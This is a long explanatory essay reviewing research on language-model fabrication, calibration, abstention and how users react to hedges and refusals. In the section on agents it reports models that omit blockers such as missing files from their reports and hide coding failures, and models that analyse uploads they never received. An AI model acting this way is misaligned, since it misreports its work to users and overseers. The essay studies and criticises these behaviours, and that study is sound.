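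RLCR makes answers longer because the model writes an analysis of its uncertainty before it states its confidence. Its output averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 for the ordinary reward. Telling the trained model to skip the analysis cut the average to 113 tokens but widened the calibration gap from 3 to 9 points, which is still a good result.

In a version trained on mathematics, Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples that included analyses of uncertainty by another model, DeepSeek-R1. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy on other kinds of questions was 43.8 percent, compared with 50.9 percent for the version trained without that step and 47.8 percent for the base model. As with R-Tuning, the loss seems to come from imitating examples, and they suspect that the model forgot some of what it had known.

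A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a second model to estimate whether each answer is right. In the paragraph experiment, this gave a gap of 7 points on familiar questions and 24 on the other sets, nearly as good as RLCR. This method can't reduce accuracy, because the answers don't change, but it requires running two large models instead of one.

### How training for reasoning brings fabrication back

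Most training for reasoning still rewards only correct answers, which favours guessing. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) studied how this affects a model's willingness to decline to answer. They trained four models on about 40,000 answerable competition maths problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know.

Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30 percent of a set of unanswerable maths questions. Afterwards it declined 8 percent, and the other three models declined 1 percent or fewer.

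One of the unanswerable problems shows what the models did instead. In the original version, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the question is which number was erased. The answer is 7, erased from the numbers 1 to 69. The unanswerable version leaves out that the numbers start with 1, so it has more than one solution. A model trained in the usual way confabulated a premise to fill the gap, that there had been 18 numbers, and answered 37. Its arithmetic was correct, since erasing 37 from the numbers 27 to 44 does leave an average of 35 7/17.

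Shi and colleagues then replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave the model a point for declining them. The table shows each model after ordinary reasoning training and after training on this mixture. The last column shows average results across five sets of answerable maths problems.

| Model | Declines unanswerable maths | Declines unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy in maths |
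|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 33.8% → 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 49.4% → 47.2% |

Three of the models learned to decline, and their accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points. Part of that may be noise. The biggest drops were on a set of only 40 competition problems, where the smallest model lost 10 points even though it had barely learned to decline. With half the problems unanswerable, some models lost more accuracy. It fell from about 55 to 45 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36 to 25 percent for Llama, but hardly changed for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

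Some of the loss may also come from faulty training data. The researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini to turn ordinary problems into unanswerable ones, but about 13 percent of the rewrites in a sample they checked by hand were not properly unanswerable. The training may therefore have rewarded the models for declining some problems they could have solved.

The results on factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, are harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues take the high rates of declining as evidence that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But all the answerable test questions were in mathematics, so a model that declined every factual question, including what the capital of France is, would score 100 percent on the unanswerable ones. R-Tuning's 91 percent abstention rate on school arithmetic shows that training on one subject can make a model decline too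 many questions in another.

### The switch that lets Claude answer

These training studies measure what goes into a model and what comes out, whereas Anthropic looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku for the mechanism that determines whether it answers. The researchers found a circuit that is on by default and leads Claude to reply that it doesn't have enough information. When a question mentions a familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, a set of features becomes active and suppresses the circuit. When the name is unfamiliar, such as Michael Batkin, those features stay inactive and Claude declines to answer.

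To check that the circuit controlled the behaviour, the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer or suppressed those for being unable to answer. Claude then quite consistently answered that Batkin plays chess. The same mechanism can lead Claude to invent facts about people whose names it merely recognises.

This suggests that fabrication doesn't need a separate mechanism. Once nothing stops Claude from answering, it produces a plausible occupation for Batkin much as it would produce a true one for Jordan. The familiarity signal is useful, since Claude would otherwise decline to talk about Jordan, but it can respond to the name when it should respond to the particular fact the user wants.

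If that is right, making the signal more accurate would reduce fabrication with the least loss of correct answers. Strengthening the default circuit would prevent some fabrications, but Claude would probably also start declining questions about moderately familiar people. Anthropic's interventions made Claude fabricate more, so they don't show how many correct answers it would still give with a stronger circuit.

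### Neurons that go with compliance

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for fabrication in individual neurons, the small units that make up each layer of a model. They asked six open models each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They then measured how much each neuron contributed as the model wrote the key words of its answer, and trained a simple classifier to predict errors from as few neurons as possible.

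The classifier needed fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons. For Gemma-3-27B, it detected wrong trivia answers with 83.6 percent accuracy, compared with 65.2 percent for the same number of randomly chosen neurons. It also usually detected made-up answers about things that don't exist, such as the manufacturer of a fictitious medicine called "volor pri octacap". The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, where it did worse on these questions than the random neurons.

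Predicting errors is different from causing them. The questions that a model always gets wrong are also likely to be the obscure ones, so the neurons might be responding to obscurity. To test for causation, the researchers multiplied the activity of the neurons by amounts from 0, which switches them off, to 3. They measured the effect on four kinds of behaviour:

- accepting a false premise, such as a question about the feathers of cats
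- adopting a false claim from a passage in the prompt
- abandoning a correct answer when the user expresses doubt
- following harmful instructions

Turning the neurons up generally increased all four, and turning them down generally had the opposite effect. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they seem to want even when it is false or unsafe. On this view, a model that invents a date is complying with an implied request for one.

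The effects were modest and uneven. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points of compliance per unit of scaling, as seems likely, switching the neurons off completely would reduce compliance by only 2 or 3 points. None of the four tests measured how often a model invents an answer to an ordinary question about an obscure fact, the behaviour the neurons are named after.

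Gao and colleagues also found that the neurons predict errors in the base models, and that their connections change relatively little during post-training. Post-training therefore doesn't seem to create this tendency. But training can change how often a model fabricates, as TruthRL and the no-contradiction reward show, so a developer doesn't have to start again from pretraining.

To protect the models' other abilities, the researchers chose how many neurons to include partly by checking that the model could still answer trivia questions with those neurons suppressed. They warn that including too many would damage its general use of language. Even so, they say that simply turning the neurons up or down is not an adequate method of control, and that reducing fabrication while keeping a model helpful remains an open problem.

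In the test with false passages, Gao and colleagues count a model as over-compliant when it follows the passage over what it learned in training. But the benchmark they used, FaithEval, scores those answers as correct, because it tests whether a model sticks to the text it is given. People who use a chatbot to search the news or summarise a contract need it to do that, since the document is often right and the model's knowledge out of date. A developer who suppressed these neurons might get a chatbot that invents fewer dates but also gives a user last year's interest rate when the page it has just retrieved has today's.

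## What released models show about guessing, abstaining and assuming

The training studies mostly used small open models. Developers of large commercial models publish less about training, but anyone can question these models and count how often they answer correctly, answer incorrectly or abstain.

### Scoring knowledge and guessing separately

An ordinary quiz score can't distinguish between two models that each know 40 percent of the answers if one admits ignorance of the rest and the other makes them up. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that can. The researchers work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models. The benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. A program wrote the questions from authoritative publications and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy.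 The models have no search tools and are told to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

A second model grades the answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0 million Btu per short ton" is incorrect. A reply that the model isn't certain without checking a table counts as not attempted. Jackson and colleagues then calculate three scores:

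- *Accuracy* is the percentage of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- *Hallucination rate* is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right.
- *The Omniscience Index* is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100.

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It gets 40 right, 5 partially right and 30 wrong, and declines to answer the other 25. Its accuracy is 40 percent, its hallucination rate is 30 out of 60, or 50 percent, and its index is 10.

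The hallucination rate is calculated only over the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a model that got 99 questions right and guessed wrongly on the last would have a rate of 100 percent. The rate falls when a model declines a question it could have answered, so a low rate can come from excessive caution as well as from good judgement. The rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the model's accuracy.

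The index has a different weakness. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth out of 36 models in 2025. In practice, every model attempted at least 42 percent of the questions.

### Whether cautious models get fewer answers right

In the 2025 results, GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39 percent. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81 percent, which works out to about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions, and Grok 4's was 64 percent, or about 39 wrong answers. Grok 4 therefore made about ten fewer errors with no loss of correct answers. Claude 4.1 Opus was right on 36 percent and wrong on about 31 percent, which gave it the best index, 4.8. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, was fairly cautious, with a hallucination rate of only 26 percent, but had much less knowledge. It still gave more wrong answers (about 22 percent) than right ones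 (16 percent).

Kalai and colleagues give a more extreme comparison between two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and abstained on 1 percent. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and abstained on 52 percent. The older model scores higher on accuracy alone, but 46 percent of the answers GPT-5-thinking-mini gave were right, against 24 percent for o4-mini.

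If the two models knew roughly the same facts, only two of the 51 extra answers that o4-mini gave per 100 questions were correct. Guesses that are right 4 percent of the time are worth very little. The models may not have known the same facts, because OpenAI changed much else between them. Still, GPT-5-thinking-mini seems unlikely to have given up many correct answers, since it got only two fewer right per 100 questions.

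Abstaining seems to lose more correct answers among the strongest models of autumn 2026. In October, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy. On the new set, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, at 68 percent, with a net score (the new name for the index) of 46, so it must have been wrong on about 22 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 percent, which together imply that it was right on about 59 percent and wrong on about 5 percent.

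| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |

(The last row adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave about nine more right answers than Carbon and 17 or 18 more wrong ones. About a third of the additional answers were correct, compared with one in 25 for o4-mini. Carbon is still the better choice for a user if an error hurts her more than about half as much as a right answer helps her. Fable 5.1 is better for someone generating leads that she will check anyway, because she gets about nine more good ones and can throw out the rest.

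These models come from different companies, so some of the gap may reflect differences in their factual knowledge. A cleaner test would run one model at several confidence thresholds, as Wei and colleagues did with a small Llama model.

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate on the list, 4 percent. Its net score was not in the top three, so it was at most 46, which limits its accuracy to about 49 percent. So the model that guessed least got at least 19 fewer questions right per 100 than the most accurate one. Argon may know less than Fable 5.1, or it may withhold answers it would have got right. The benchmark can't show which, because it records only that a question went unanswered.

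Comparing Google's models over time gives a more favourable picture. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports an accuracy of 54 percent and a hallucination rate of 88 percent for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which together mean about 40 wrong answers per 100 questions. Carbon gave about five on a harder set of questions, and its accuracy was slightly higher, at 59 percent. Google evidently removed most of the errors without falling below the earlier model's accuracy. Carbon might still have scored higher if it had guessed as freely as its predecessor, so the comparison doesn't rule out some loss of accuracy from its caution.

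Reasoning before answering seems to help some models decide when to abstain. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that two early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, declined more questions than their counterparts without reasoning. OpenAI suggested that they used the extra thinking to recognise what they didn't know. But o4-mini, also a reasoning model, declined almost no questions. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that training for reasoning can remove a model's tendency to decline.

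### Long answers with sources

People who use chatbots for work usually ask for an explanation and then ask about it, rather than asking for a single date or number. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested models in conversations like this, starting with 950 questions about law, medical guidelines, research papers and programming. Another language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions. Except in programming, the researchers graded individual factual claims, which the models had been told to support with citations.

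A claim could fail because the model got the reference wrong or because a correct reference didn't support the claim. For example, one model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but claimed that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. To catch errors like this, the grading program had to fetch the full text of the source, including PDFs.

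Without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged a failure rate of 60.0 percent across the four fields, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning 53.8 percent. Search cut these to 30.2 and 38.2 percent. It helped much more with finding real sources than with describing them correctly, as the results for questions about research papers show:

| Model | Wrong reference | Claim not supported by the reference |
|---|---|---|
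| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Fan and colleagues suggest that titles appear all over the web, whereas a paper's details often appear only in the paper itself, usually in a PDF that the models could not open from a link. Search also didn't help GPT-5.2 on the legal questions, where its rate was 33.5 percent without search and 35.6 percent with it.

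The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the grader was checked against two human annotators on only ten responses. It agreed with them on 87.9 percent of judgements about whether a source supported a claim. A claim counted as unsupported in this test can also be true but cited to the wrong source. Such a claim is still ill-grounded, and a reader who follows the citation will waste her time.

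More reasoning did not reliably make models limit themselves to claims they could support, which would have lowered their failure rates. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's failure rate fell from 46.4 percent with no reasoning to 28.8 percent with a little, rose to 33.5 percent with a medium amount, and fell to 25.7 percent with the most. Across these settings, the number of different references it cited rose steadily from 647 to 920. The reasoning setting made almost no difference for Opus 4.5. Longer, more detailed answers leave more room for error. Chen and colleagues had the opposite problem when their model learned to score well by saying very little.

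Failure rates rose in later turns of the conversations that required citations. Fan and colleagues think the models build on their own earlier mistakes, and found that 3 to 20 percent of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared later. That can't explain the whole increase if most wrong references never reappear. Follow-up questions also tend to ask for finer detail, which is harder to support, so the questions could account for part of the rise. In programming conversations, failure rates fell in later turns because the conversations started with a broad task, such as building an application, and narrowed to fixing one function.

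### Obscure facts are harder than imaginary ones

Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with 350 short questions. Some were about artworks and research papers that didn't exist. Others, worded the same way, were about real but obscure ones, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models were more likely to abstain when the item was imaginary and to make something up when it was real.

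We would expect this from the mechanism that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a familiar name switches off the tendency to decline. An obscure real painting, unlike an imaginary one, appears in the training text just enough for the model to treat it as familiar, but not enough to supply the date or dimensions that the user wants. A developer who tests a model only on fictitious medicines will therefore overestimate how well it handles rare real ones, which are the ones doctors ask about.

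The effect of reasoning again depended on the model. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more often, especially on obscure items, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less often.

### Which weaknesses have faded

HalluHard's models were already several releases old by late 2026, and findings about language models go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend to the results. They called a finding "expired" if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained by September 2026. They found that 44 percent had expired, 34 percent had weakened, 16 percent had persisted and 6 percent had grown stronger.

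One expired finding is that models fabricate citations. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55 percent of the works it cited didn't exist. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely invented a citation. Some other models still invent citations, but a finding can expire when the overall trend changes, even if a few models keep the fault. Another expired finding is that models abandon correct answers when a user challenges them.

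Models still invent niche facts and names of software packages, though less often than they did. Kalai and Vempala's theory predicts roughly this split between publication titles and niche facts, because titles usually appear many times in the training text, while a niche fact may appear only once. Errors about such facts should remain wherever a model answers from memory and won't abstain.

The decline is also evidence against the idea that fabrication is part of what makes models useful. Over the same two years, models became far more capable, including in mathematics and programming, while inventing fewer references. If the inventions had been necessary, someone should have noticed the models getting worse at something. But a trend across 20 models doesn't explain why the citations improved. The newer models may remember more titles, or they may leave out the ones they are unsure of.

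### When an agent has to assume, ask or stop

The best case for filling in missing information comes from agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages. A chatbot that can't answer one question can go on to the next, but an agent that stops at step 4 of 20 leaves the 16 later steps undone, including some that may not have depended on the missing information.

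Suppose a user asks an agent to write a program that adds up each customer's orders from a file, and the file isn't there. The agent could stop, or ask where the file is. It could also make up a few rows of orders, write the program, test it on those rows and hand it over. Programmers often use placeholder data like this. The made-up rows contribute to the result, which makes them functional in Cummins's sense, and they benefit the user, who can run a tested program once she finds her file.

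None of that is confabulation if the agent reports that the file was missing and that it tested the program on invented rows. It would be confabulation to present the invented totals as her customers' real ones, and doing so wouldn't help the work continue.

Whether an agent should state an assumption or ask depends on how confident it is and how much harm a mistake would do. For example, an agent reading a file with dates such as 03/04 might be 90 percent sure that the day comes first. Asking takes two minutes of the user's time. If the agent states its assumption and is wrong, the user notices it in the report and spends ten minutes having the job redone. The expected loss is therefore one minute, so stating the assumption is better than asking. If the agent is only 70 percent sure, the expected loss rises to three minutes and asking is better.

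Now suppose the agent doesn't state its assumption. If the assumption is wrong, the user discovers the error after a month of wrong invoices, which take her five hours to sort out. At 90 percent confidence, the expected loss is 30 minutes, which is 30 times the expected loss when the agent states the assumption. The guess is no worse than before, but the loss is larger because she discovers the error later.

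Whether an agent should ask or assume also depends on the task. If it is working overnight and a question would delay the job until morning, it is often best to make an assumption and state it, even with modest confidence. If the next step is to delete files or pay somebody, the agent should wait, because reporting the assumption afterwards can't undo a mistake. Long tasks are also riskier. An agent that makes ten independent assumptions, each 95 percent likely to be right, has only about a 60 percent chance of getting them all right. Listing the ten would let the user find a wrong one without checking all the work.

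Fan and colleagues looked for made-up packages, imports and function calls in programming answers. They found at least one in 32.2 percent of responses by GPT-5.2 with reasoning, or 15.8 percent with web search. For Opus 4.5, the figures were 25.7 percent without search and 29.0 percent with it. An agent that runs its own code will usually get an error message when it calls a function that doesn't exist, and can then try something else, but it gets no error message when it reads 3 April as 4 March.

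The same distinction applies to the blackboard problem that Shi and colleagues gave their models. The answer "37, if there were 18 numbers" would have been correct and would have shown the user what her question left out.

### Missing images and missing files

Sometimes the missing information is the user's own document. Uploads can fail without warning, so a person may ask about a chart the model never received. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, reports that OpenAI tested this by deleting the images from questions about images, and its o3 model still answered 86.7 percent of the time. That model dates from 2025, and Hetzscholdt considers later training uneven from one version to the next.

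It is hard to see any benefit in a made-up analysis of a file that failed to upload. A model guessing at an obscure birthday may at least get the century right, but here it has no evidence at all. Telling the user that the upload failed also causes her unusually little trouble, because she can repeat it in seconds. If she doesn't know, she may spend an afternoon working from the made-up analysis.

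Hetzscholdt blames the way people judge the two kinds of failure. A refusal is visible and draws complaints about "over-refusal", while a made-up analysis looks like success. One of his remedies is for the system to report what it read. That could work even when the model doesn't detect that a file is missing, since the software that handles the upload can check whether it arrived.

A more recent problem is that agents sometimes run into an obstacle and don't report it. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra did. In two tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden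 failures mean for you*, relays a report by the technology site The New Stack that Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures, but doesn't say which model it was compared with. We also can't tell from a doubling alone whether this happens in one task out of ten or one out of a thousand.

A model that lacks someone's birthday can only guess or admit that it doesn't have the date. An agent that leaves an obstacle out of its report, such as an error when opening a file, has the relevant fact in its log. Bortolotti's defence of confabulation depends on the true account being unavailable, so it doesn't support this agent. If the agent reports that everything is finished, "confabulation" may be too mild a word, because the claim contradicts evidence the agent already has.

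The omission doesn't appear to be necessary for the work either. OpenAI reports that additional instructions substantially reduce it in Codex, its programming agent. Similarly, in Chen's experiment, one instruction nearly eliminated a model's claims to have a personal past. Both results would be surprising if the models' work depended on these faults.

### Invented precedents in court

When a lawyer files a chatbot's invented precedents, opposing counsel and the judge have to search for cases that never existed. Hetzscholdt reports more than 2,000 court cases with sanctions over AI errors, and mentions a refund by the consulting firm Deloitte. This count can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with a chatbot or how many fabrications went unnoticed. The lawyer saves some research time if the citations are correct, but these cases show that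 when they aren't, the client, the other side and the court share the loss with her.

A precedent that doesn't exist is easy to expose, since anyone who looks it up will find nothing. With web search, the models in HalluHard mostly cited real sources, yet about a third of their claims on legal questions still failed the check. Misuse of a real judgment is harder to catch, because someone has to read the judgment to see that it doesn't support the claim.

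## How people respond to guesses, hedges and refusals

A guess labeled as a guess gives the user the same content as a confabulation, so the label's value depends on how the user reacts to it. They might check the answer, ignore the label or reject a good guess. If the chatbot declines to answer, they might look elsewhere or switch to a chatbot that guesses. Researchers have studied most of these reactions in experiments, but they have much less evidence about what people do when they use chatbots for their own purposes.

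### "I'm not sure, but"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, worded either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but...").

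| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Wanted to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

The first-person hedge made people more accurate and less keen to use the system. The effects of the impersonal hedge were smaller and could be due to chance.

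Kim and colleagues added the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. People in the first-person group did about as well on unhedged answers as on hedged ones, so the hedges seem to have made this group warier of the whole system.

An exploratory analysis shows what happened to good and bad guesses separately. These are the percentages of questions that people got right:

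| What people saw | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Answers from the AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Answers with a first-person hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |

A right answer was still useful with the hedge, and a wrong one did much less harm. But a hedged wrong answer still left people worse informed than no answer. The impersonal hedge removed more of the benefit of right answers, cutting people's accuracy from 94.8 to 83.1 percent when the AI was right.

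Without hedges, a right answer raised accuracy by about 11 points and a wrong one lowered it by about 32, so it took about three right answers to make up for each wrong one. With a first-person hedge, the gain was about 11 points and the loss about 13. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate system, unhedged answers would help them on balance only if more than about 75 percent were right, compared with about 53 percent for hedged answers.

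The participants without the AI were the most accurate group and spent 1.6 minutes per question, compared with 2.1 minutes for those who saw unhedged answers. They relied on their own web searches for 93 percent of questions, compared with 19 percent in the unhedged group. However, these conditions were unusually favorable to abstention, because the AI was wrong half the time and the web was available. Also, nobody in the group without the AI had asked a chatbot for help and been refused.

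The wording of a hedge can greatly affect whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers 4 percent of the time when they opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96 percent with "I am certain it's". A hedged answer that people rely on only 4 percent of the time is little different from an abstention. By contrast, Kim and colleagues' participants agreed with most of the hedged answers, perhaps because these came with an explanation and links.

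### Labels that didn't improve decisions

People also need some way to act on a warning. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be right. Given one right and one wrong answer, people who read the model's standard explanations rated the right one higher only about 60 percent of the time. The model's internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75 to 78 percent of the time, so the explanations left out some of the information in those probabilities.

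Longer explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, versus 24 to 34 for short ones) made people more confident in an answer but no better at judging whether it was right. This is a particular problem with confabulation because a model can give plausible reasons for an invented answer as easily as for a true one.

Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases where the hedge matched the model's internal confidence. People became better at judging which of the model's answers were right, but their own answers to multiple-choice questions did not improve. They mostly lacked the knowledge to find a better answer. When they overruled the model, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web, which probably explains why hedges helped them more.

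More detailed uncertainty labels can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) gave 192 people medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Some people saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and some saw the uncertain words highlighted. None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Highlighting words raised agreement with the AI from 67 to 73 percent, and scoring each step cut the share of questions on which people clicked a link from 56 to 32 percent. People may feel less need to check an answer when the display looks thorough. The labels were also not very reliable, because the model that produced the scores was often overconfident.

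Even a reliable confidence score can mislead people who misunderstand it. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), some people took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the proportion of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. In the researchers' experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels and sources had small effects on how people saw an answer, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether it was correct.

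### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A chatbot that always answers can also affect whether its users admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

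In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36 percent of questions when they had no AI and 6 percent when they could consult one. In another, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28 to 10 percent, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76. Paying people ten cents for each right answer and charging them ten cents for each wrong one made them consult the AI less and get more questions right. When reminded of the payments before every question, people declined 41 percent without AI, but still only 8 percent with it. The effect was just as strong when the AI's answer appeared unrequested.

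These people chose to consult the AI for most questions and felt more confident afterwards, even though they knew less than they would have without it. Their satisfaction would have been a poor measure of whether it had helped. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test an AI that abstained or labelled its answers as guesses. Showing people the same wrong answers labelled as guesses would reveal how much of the harm came from the lack of a warning.

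### Ratings that reward guessing

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) directly compared correct answers, false answers and refusals. The study showed 599 people 18 general questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance. The AI refused to answer none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. People were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, then refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

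The results imply average satisfaction of about 3.8 on the five-point scale for a correct answer, 3.0 for a false one and 1.4 for a refusal. When refusals were rare, giving a reason, such as a lack of relevant information, raised satisfaction with them from 1.2 to 1.9. Giving a reason made no significant difference when the AI refused four times.

Such ratings matter because developers often base post-training on a reward model, a program that predicts which answers raters will prefer. If the rewards matched these satisfaction ratings, a wrong answer would score 3.0 and an abstention 1.4, so a model would score higher by guessing even when it was certain to be wrong. That favours guessing even more than ordinary tests do, since they give errors and abstentions the same score.

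Nahar and colleagues found that people were more satisfied when they thought the AI was more confident, which is some evidence that raters like confidence itself. But people also thought the AI was more confident when it was right, so the correlation doesn't show that confidence alone pleased them.

Nahar and colleagues didn't train a model on their ratings, so the effect on training is an inference. Chen and colleagues' experiments, which used a language model as the rater, give that inference mixed support. Rewarding general quality increased errors in long answers but not in short ones. Developers can weaken the incentive by rewarding correctness separately from satisfaction, as training methods that penalise wrong answers already do.

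### Would users leave?

In 2025, Wei Xing argued that people who are used to getting an answer to everything would abandon a chatbot that often said "I don't know". If so, developers have a commercial reason to let their models guess, even if they know how to prevent it.

The experiments partly support this argument. Individual refusals clearly annoy people, and first-person hedges made participants in Kim and colleagues' study less willing to use the system. *Learning from AVA* (2026) quotes users of a policy research tool that abstains when it lacks evidence. One said that if it kept abstaining, they were "just going to go and use Google." Another found "I don't know" very useful and called it half of the answer.

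However, Nahar and colleagues also asked people to rate the system overall, including whether they intended to use it again. The ratings were about the same whether it refused none, 11 percent or 22 percent of the questions. Only people with a strong need for definite answers preferred the system that never refused, by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. These people were also worse at telling false answers from correct ones, so guessing may be most misleading to the users who prefer it.

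This is the closest thing to a test of Xing's argument, but it is a loose one. The participants were paid to finish a session of about 17 minutes and had no other chatbot to switch to. A system that refused half of their questions might also have fared much worse.

No one seems to have published usage data that would settle the matter. Ordinary conversation logs would not be enough. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they record what users say next but mostly not what they believe or decide. A user who stops typing may have given up on the chatbot or gone to check its answer. A company could find out by randomly giving some users a more cautious version and comparing how many people in each group still use the chatbot months later.

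Benchmark results can't fill this gap either, because a model that abstains on half of a set of difficult questions may rarely abstain on what people usually ask. Confident mistakes can also drive users away. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed said that if an AI expressed high confidence and was wrong, "I would probably not use AI again."

### What a useful warning would contain

User ratings also leave out the public's interest in accurate information. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, addresses that interest by examining chatbots' "confidence problem". Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and its staff assessed the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Its criteria are factuality, timeliness, consistency, civic responsibility and transparency, which includes whether a chatbot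 communicates uncertainty and acknowledges its limitations.

The chatbots gave accurate answers to many questions, and none repeated the main misinformation about the sensitive civic topics. But some presented outdated information as current, and several gave a single answer to questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

A general hedge would do little about these faults. Someone in Scotland who asks about a rule that applies only in England needs to be told that the answer is for England, and a warning that the chatbot might be wrong doesn't tell her that. Inconsistency is harder to notice for someone who asks once and sees a single confident answer than for Full Fact's staff, who could see an answer change from one day to the next.

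### From slogans to medical advice

In brainstorming, an idea can be useful without being true. Shane Orlick, president of the writing-tool company Jasper, called hallucinations "an added bonus" in a report by Fortune (2023), because customers got angles they would never have thought of. This is a vendor's anecdote, and it doesn't show that customers had to mistake anything for fact to benefit. The startup founder Habib, quoted by Fortune (2024), wanted models to act as "conjecture machines" whose proposals someone then filters. A marketing team could use a list headed "invented ideas, check any facts" just as well as one without the heading, but would have nothing to use if the model abstained.

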